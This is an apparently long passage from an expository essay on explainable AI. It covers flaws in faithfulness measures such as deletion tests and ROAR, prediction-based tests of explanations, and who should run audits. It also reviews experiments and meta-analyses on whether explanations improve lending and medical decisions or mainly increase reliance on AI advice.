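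*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with a third, infidelity, which measures how badly attribution scores predict the change in output when someone alters the inputs. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims. A list of inputs could mean "the decision depended on these" or "these were enough", so its author must say which before anyone can check it. That seems right, so a developer should write out the claim before choosing a test.

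### Why unnatural inputs distort the result

A tester who deletes a word or part of a picture has to replace it with something, such as a special mask token or a grey square, and the model may never have seen anything like the replacement. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The model never learned what to do with a mask token, so when one replaces the word, the output depends mostly on the random starting values and other training settings. Every deletion score for this model is measured against that arbitrary output.

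Hase and colleagues recommend also training the model on inputs with random deletions. This lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, but it can't help someone who has to test a finished model.

Another remedy is to delete the supposedly important inputs from the training and test data, train a new model and see how much accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR (remove and retrain). The new model has been trained on data with deletions, but it isn't the model that needs explaining, and it may use information the original ignored. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. The test also takes a lot of computation, with five training runs for each method and each level of deletion.

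ROAR can also give an explanation a higher score because of the shape of the area it marks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. The retrained model was right 71% of the time when they deleted pixels at random, but only 28% of the time when they deleted one random rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a far better explanation, even though neither choice used any information about the model.

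Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps from real attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant designed to correct a related fault. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes that fault as the shape of the deleted area revealing the class. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, reports that a deliberately absurd heat map called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures.

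A good deletion score therefore means little unless the tester also deletes the same number of randomly chosen inputs, in the same shape, and compares the scores. With loan data, the tester can often avoid unnatural inputs by taking replacement values from similar real applicants.

### Planting a known cause

A tester can also build a fault into a model and check whether the explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. They counted the network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class. In other versions, they used stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

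When the X-ray contained the tag, four attribution methods marked it. Their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the methods also tended to mark the tag when applied to a normal network that ignored it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

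An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. On these, three of the four methods produced different maps for the faulty and normal networks, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' scale counts as weak. But the engineer has only the faulty network, and would need a normal one to notice the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answer for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation. With an explanation but no warning about false cues, it was 3 for all three explanation methods tested. After a warning, it stayed at 3 for two methods and fell to 2 for the third, TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance. Explanations made people more doubtful, but people rejected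 the model only when they knew what to look for and had a tool to test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected cues. The LIME newsgroup example also shows that this can happen, since "Posting" looks odd at the top of a list of reasons even to someone who wasn't expecting it. A blurred background is much harder to notice.

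Finding a planted cause shows that a method can find that kind of cue at that strength. Natural faults are often weaker and may involve several inputs at once, so the method may still miss them. Tests that plant hints to check a language model's written reasoning have the same limitation.

### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers can check a faithfulness measure by applying it to a model whose reasons they already know. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) did this with decision trees trained on pictures of simple shapes. The true explanation was the set of pixels the tree checked when classifying a picture, weighted by how well each split separated the training data. Four measures, including infidelity, should have given this explanation a perfect score, but the best was 30% off. The researchers concluded that none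 was reliable enough for real use.

Some of that error may come from the answer key. As in the toy lender's tree, a path can include an input that made no difference to the decision. A split that matters a lot across the training data may also have little effect on one picture. A measure could therefore be right to give such an explanation less than a perfect score.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures for explanations in words. They altered what two language models "knew", mainly by putting false facts in the prompt, so that two versions of a model would give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, for example, one version should say no because Berlin is, and the other because London is. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. A measure $F$ is then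 scored by how often it prefers the faithful explanation $u_i$ to the unfaithful one $v_i$:

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u_i,v_i)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[F(u_i)>F(v_i)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs. Choosing at random gives 50%.

They tested seven measures on fact-checking, analogies, counting and reasoning in several steps:

- One inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word.
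- One checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.
- Four interfere with the chain of thought, by cutting it short, adding mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots.
- One, CC-SHAP, compares the inputs that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

All seven measures often did no better than random choice. Those with a continuous score outperformed pass-or-fail measures, partly because pass-or-fail measures produce many ties, which the formula counts as failures.

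This is a serious warning against relying on any single score, though the built-in truth is less certain for some tasks than others. In the Paris example, a model that ignored the false fact would answer yes, so a "no" is good evidence that the edit worked. In one counting question, the researchers reclassified a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, which leaves the number of fruits unchanged. A model would give the same answer if it ignored both edits, so the answer alone doesn't show whether it used them.

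### Judging an explanation by its predictions

An explanation of an ordinary trained model can't be checked against the model's actual reasons, because nobody knows them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that there may be no unique correct explanation, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, and a network can have several mechanisms that would each produce the same output.

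One way to test an explanation is to check what it predicts about the model's output on new inputs, which anyone who can run the model can do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used this approach. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor guesses the model's output for a changed input before and after reading the explanation.

Suppose a reader knows that the toy lender refused an applicant with a stable income, a default and a short history, and has to predict its decisions for the other seven possible applicants. Without an explanation, the reader guesses that the lender refuses everyone with a default and approves everyone else, which is right for five of the seven. The table shows how the reader's predictions change with each of four explanations, and what share of the possible improvement each one provides.

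| Explanation | Correct predictions | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| "We refuse anyone with a default." | 5 of 7 | 0% |
| "We approve only people who meet all three conditions." | 4 of 7 | −50% |
| "Without the default, or with a long history, we would have approved you." | 6 of 7 | 50% |
| "We approve anyone who meets two of the three conditions." | 7 of 7 | 100% |

All four explanations fit the original refusal, so an applicant who saw only that decision could not tell which were false. Testing them on seven new cases is enough to identify the false ones. The third explanation corrects the reader's guess about applicants with a default, a stable income and a long history, but it doesn't cover applicants whose only advantage is a clean record.

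The score depends on which cases the tester chooses. If the tester changed only the applicant's income, the reader would be right without an explanation, so even the complete rule would show no improvement. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) derives its test cases from each explanation's own claims, so it does not penalise an explanation for things it never mentioned. On those cases, the third explanation gets the same perfect score as the full rule, because it is right about both cases it covers. The paper notes that simple claims pass this test more easily, and it reports how informative each explanation is alongside its accuracy.

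For a real model, the number of cases also matters. Suppose a reader predicts 40 of 50 cases correctly without the explanation and 43 with it, having changed four predictions from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least this good would still happen about 19% of the time.

A predictor can also score well by using its own knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests people, which shows whether the explanations help their intended readers.

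The gains that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found don't extend to every task. *Would this change your answer?* studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two ordinary models didn't help any of five predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

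Prediction tests suit claims about behaviour, but they can't show how a model reaches its outputs, because two models can give the same output for every input and compute it differently. Testing the claim that a language model identified Texas before naming Austin requires intervening on the model's internal computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

### Who should run the tests

A company that supplies both the model and the explanation can make the explanation misleading without changing the model's decisions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that altering an image can change its heat map arbitrarily while the model's output stays the same. The supplier may not need to tamper with anything, because attribution methods disagree often enough that it can try different methods and baselines until it gets an explanation it likes.

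Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names those with the largest contributions. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could choose a reference profile with the applicant's own postcode, which would make the postcode's contribution exactly zero. American rules require the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered, but don't prescribe a single method for selecting those reasons.

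The choice of test matters as much as the choice of explanation. Shanklin and colleagues show that the reasons this procedure selects are exactly those that maximise a version of a published faithfulness measure. A lender that used the procedure and graded its notices with that version would always get the highest possible score.

A supplier's own tests are still useful for finding faults, since it has no reason to deceive its own engineers. When the explanation is meant to satisfy an applicant, a court or a regulator, someone independent should choose the test and the cases after the supplier has committed to the explanation. The tester should use the system that makes the real decisions, with inputs that look like ordinary applications, because a supplier could build a system that treats unnatural inputs differently. Randomisation tests usually require the model's parameters, and retraining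 also requires the data. A prediction test requires only permission to run the model, so a regulator could demand one without asking the lender for its parameters or data.

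## Whether explanations help people decide better

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness without improving its reader's decisions. Loan officers and doctors must choose whether to follow an AI system's advice or override it, so the useful measure for them is how often their final decisions are correct. Researchers can measure this by giving people cases with known answers.

### The comparison that isolates the explanation

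Suppose loan officers predict repayment correctly 65% of the time on their own and 76% of the time with a system that gives advice and explains it. The advice alone could have produced the whole gain. To find out what the explanations add, researchers need a group that gets the same advice without explanations.

Even then, a single figure can be misleading. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as how often people agree with an AI system when it is wrong. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting advice that is right. In the table, an invented loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no predictions with a system that is right on 80 of them.

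| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 cases) | 64 | 68 |
| Follows wrong advice (20 cases) | 8 | 12 |
| Agrees with the system | 72 | 80 |
| Decides correctly | 76 | 76 |

The explanations led the officer to agree with the system in 80 cases, up from 72. Four decisions changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed the same. In a survey, the officer might well report trusting the system more, and the lender could mistake that for success.

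Accuracy can also rise although nobody gets better at spotting errors. If a share $p$ of the advice is right, and the officer follows right advice at rate $a$ and wrong advice at rate $b$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b).$$

More agreement with the advice raises accuracy as long as $p\,\Delta a>(1-p)\,\Delta b$, where $p$ is the share of advice that is right, and $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the percentage-point increases in how often people follow right and wrong advice. When $p$ is 80%, accuracy still rises if $\Delta b$ is just under four times $\Delta a$. An officer who accepted all the advice without reading it would be right 80% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in either column of the table.

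When the system is more accurate than its user, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that it is naive to call this human oversight, since the system would do at least as well by itself. A stricter standard is complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either one alone. Teams rarely reach it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

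### The average effect across studies

The largest recent summary, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose the right answer in classification tasks, and all compared separate groups of people, so nobody could carry over what they had learned under one condition to another.

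The results are in standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a value of 0.5 means a gain of 6 points.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
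| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With the same 12-point spread, advice with an explanation improves decisions by about 6 points over no help, but only about 1 of those points comes from the explanation.

Even the benefit of adding explanations to AI advice is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from dropping participants afterwards. The effect over AI advice alone was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in the low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

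The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, which are too close together to rank. Results varied between studies, so the small average does not show that explanations never help. But Haag found that five unusual results caused most of the variation, and the average without them was 0.10. A small effect therefore seems to be the normal outcome of the experiments so far, rather than an average of large successes and large failures.

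The meta-analysis leaves out decision time, estimates on a continuous scale, and studies in which people saw explanations only after deciding, as they might in training. It also does not cover engineers looking for faults or the needs of people subject to a decision.

### Contrasting results in medicine

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors gain more from explanations than the online volunteers in many of these experiments. Doctors might gain more because they can judge an explanation against their own knowledge.

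Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a system that names the visible signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and outlines them on the picture (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). They tested it with 116 clinicians, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. In a follow-up, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025). Weina Jin and colleagues ran a similar study in 2024 with neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from scans, using a heat map of the scan as the explanation.

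| Who decided | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Dermatologists, melanoma, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons, brain tumours | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The advice helped in both studies that had an unaided condition, and adding an explanation contributed less than a percentage point more. Only the 2025 study found a statistically significant gain from explanations.

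In the 2024 study, the explanations changed the clinicians' attitudes much more than their diagnoses. Confidence rose by about 12% and trust in the system by about 18%. Agreement with the system went from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the system was wrong, agreement went from 63.0% to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. This pattern is similar to that of the hypothetical loan officer.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result in 2025. The system was more accurate, the dermatologists had no extra questions to answer, and they saw only the explanation in which the system was most confident. Some of the 2.8-point gain could also come from practice, because every dermatologist judged the same 16 pictures twice, first with plain advice and at least two weeks later with explanations, and no group judged them twice without explanations. The researchers reply that doctors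 are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the studies they cite are about radiology, and people can get better at a task without remembering individual pictures. Among the 25 dermatologists tested on site, the gain was not significant, though a test that small could easily miss a real gain.

### The radiologists' seven points

The largest medical gain comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without help. The other groups each got one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step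 reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 12.2 points more often than those who worked unaided.

However, the groups did not get equally good advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists adopted a correct diagnosis roughly nine times out of ten, so the one extra correct diagnosis could alone account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

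Spitzer and colleagues checked whether differences in the correctness of the advice explained the result by keeping only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the difference was no longer significant. The ranked list, which had performed worst of the three in the full data, scored 95.8%. The researchers object that this check excludes the cases where the advice mattered most, and they report that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remains in a regression that adjusts for the correctness of the advice. The objection is fair, but with only 23 and 24 radiologists in the two groups, the experiment can't show that the reasoning itself raised accuracy by seven points.

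The abstract attributes the gain to reasoning that helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When the first diagnosis on that list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. With the bare diagnosis, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. Radiologists who read the reasoning were therefore no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw none.

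### When the model is biased

Doctors can add the most when the model has a systematic fault. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model, and some from models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. When the model was biased, these maps marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

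Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference of about 2 points that was not statistically significant. So the heat maps did little to protect patients from biased models, which is where people most often hope explanations will help.

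Heat maps may be a poor format for helping people decide. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution heat maps often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations based on similar cases or on named medical concepts did better in several studies. The reviewers call the evidence fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

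### Effects on right and wrong advice

Two experiments from 2026 report right and wrong advice separately, which makes it possible to see where a change in accuracy comes from.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had prompted the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

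None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the mildly persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect. The extremely persuasive style mostly slowed people down, perhaps because they found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with right ones, and sometimes more. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could have noticed that a fluent explanation didn't mean the prediction was correct.

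Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. An AI system's predictions, based on each car's photographs and technical data together, were right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw its separate predictions from the photographs and from the data, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
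|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With explanations | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Between the first row and the last, people became about 10 points more likely to follow right advice and about 8 points more likely to follow wrong advice. They mostly agreed more often, and accuracy rose because the advice was usually right, so the last column alone doesn't show that more information makes people better judges. By the formula above, the same shift would have lowered accuracy if less than about 47% of the advice had been right. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups.

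Showing the separate verdicts changed what participants did only when the verdicts agreed. Participants then followed wrong advice 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

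### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that so many explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, and accept the advice if checking isn't worth it. Suppose a correct answer earns a participant £1 and 20% of the advice is wrong. Even a perfect check would then earn them only 20p more on average. An explanation that takes as long to examine as the task takes to do doesn't make checking any easier, so most people won't use it to check the advice.

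Many experiments have used explanations of that kind. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI system's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated a meal's nutritional content from a photograph, and the explanation listed ingredients for which they had to make the same kind of estimate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not affect overreliance. In hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who got explanations followed wrong advice less often than people who got only the answer. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when the researchers paid more for correct answers. This suggests that overreliance is partly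 a choice, and that designers can influence it.

Fok makes the stronger claim that explanations help a person and a system together do better than either alone only if they let the person verify the system's answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, since anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Like the evidence for a "yes" answer to an NP problem, the path is quick to check even if it was hard to find. However, a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. For a factual question, a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer can also let the person verify it.

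A list of the words or facts that influenced a prediction doesn't let a person check whether the prediction is correct. If a system predicts that an applicant will default and cites a short credit history, the loan officer learns something about the system but still can't check whether the applicant will repay. No explanation can make that possible, because the outcome isn't known yet. The officer can only verify the inputs, for example whether a recorded default belongs to this applicant.

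This account fits the proof by Guo and colleagues that an explanation gives an ideal agent no new information. Real people can still benefit if the explanation saves them work. The account also means that faithfulness matters less here than elsewhere. For example, a path through a maze is just as easy to check if the system found it by some other method.

### How well the checking account holds up

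Fok lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21, people with explanations did not outperform both the system alone and people alone. In three they did, but they performed equally well when given only the system's answer and its confidence. In the other five, the explanations seemed to be why people did better, and all five let people verify the answer. However, Fok sorted the explanations into verifiable and unverifiable after the results were published, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to see it as verifiable.

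A study of fact-checking provides some independent support. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let people judging claims open the sources behind an AI system's verdict. They used the sources to check the system whether or not it was right and whatever confidence it reported. When the system also gave a written explanation, they opened the sources less often, though they went back to them if the explanation seemed weak or flawed. People can therefore accept a fluent explanation instead of using it to check the verdict, at least when nothing in it looks wrong.

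The medical results fit this pattern less well. A dermatologist can look at the outlined area and see whether the named sign of melanoma is there, so those explanations should make checking easy, yet they produced a significant gain in only one of two studies. Step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists definite claims to compare with the scan, but they agreed with wrong diagnoses no less often with it than without it. Mazes are unusual because a valid path fully proves the answer, whereas a doctor who confirms that a sign is present may have checked only one step of the diagnosis, since some harmless moles show the same signs.

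The weaker version of the account, that people check more when checking takes less effort, has good experimental support, though mainly from one artificial task. Fok's stronger version, that explanations help only when they allow verification, goes beyond the evidence. It is still a useful warning for lenders and hospitals, because most of their decisions depend on predictions that nobody can verify at the time.

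### Other ways to support the decision

A designer can make people think before they accept the AI's advice, instead of improving the explanation. This is called cognitive forcing, and one way to do it is to make people wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment, but people also followed correct advice less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

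According to the formula, when advice is right 80% of the time, forcing people to think raises accuracy only if agreement with wrong advice falls by more than four times as many percentage points as agreement with right advice. When advice is right 95% of the time, agreement with wrong advice has to fall by more than 19 times as many. Making people more suspicious of all advice therefore becomes more likely to do harm as systems get more accurate.

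It is also unclear when the system should show its suggestions. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first protects their judgement from the system's influence. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and made little difference afterwards. Doctors who have already decided may resist good advice as well as bad.

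Another proposal is to drop the recommendation and show evidence for and against each option. A loan officer might see that a stable income favours repayment and that a recent default counts against it. Mishra and colleagues credit the computer scientist Tim Miller with the idea that explanations should give people evidence to weigh, instead of supporting a conclusion the system has already reached. They also cite an experiment in which people gave opinions on separate aspects of a decision and discussed their disagreements with the system. This led them to rely on the system more appropriately than a conventional explanation did.

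The ranked list that the radiologists saw was similar to this proposal. It gave a reason for each of five diagnoses, yet radiologists often settled on the first one even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so people stop considering what isn't on it. Because the ranking still amounted to a recommendation, this is not a fair test of Miller's idea. It does suggest that the options should appear in no particular order, with a reminder that the answer may be something else.

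A designer can also tell people how likely the advice is to be right in each case. In earlier work, Marusich and colleagues found that showing a measure of uncertainty with the prediction led to better decisions than showing the prediction alone. This is plausible because a good estimate of uncertainty differs between right and wrong advice, while a persuasive explanation can sound the same for both. But the estimate has to be accurate. A system that assigns high confidence to wrong advice about an unfamiliar kind of case will still mislead people.

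### Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

If explanations add so little to good advice, a hospital could put its effort into testing the advice instead. The philosopher Alex London made the best-known case for this in 2019. He points out that medicine has always used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has long helped people with bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to give treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful evidence that something works should count for more than an explanation of why it works.

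Overall, the experiments support him. AI advice raised the skin specialists' and neurosurgeons' accuracy by five or six points, and adding explanations raised it by about one more.

One reply is that a reliability figure is an average over the test cases. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk was accurate on the hospital's records, but it would have been dangerous if doctors had used it to decide who needed treatment. People found that fault by reading the model. London could answer that the hospital had tested the wrong thing and needed evidence about what happens to patients when doctors act on the score. This is right, but such a trial would have put asthma patients at risk to find a fault that people could see by looking at a chart.

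The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner, treats a different population or installs an update, so its reliability has to be measured repeatedly.

In their 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues accept that thorough validation is important, but think doctors also need transparency to build justified trust and judge the system's suggestions case by case. Their own results don't show that explanations achieve this. Clinicians' trust rose with explanations, but it was practically the same whether the system was confident or uncertain, at 6.95 and 6.96 on the study's scale. Jabbour's experiment also gives reason for doubt, since most of the harm from biased advice remained when clinicians could see what the model was relying on.

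The best objection to relying on tests alone is that explanations help some readers more than others. A doctor with a few minutes per patient rarely catches a model's faults from a heat map, and would probably be better served by a well-tested system with an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. A specialist who examines the model before the hospital buys it has more time, can look for patterns across thousands of cases, and can test a suspicion by running the model again. Reliability figures also don't help a patient whose record contains an error, because a system that is right 95% of the time will still give a confident wrong answer if someone has entered the wrong blood test.
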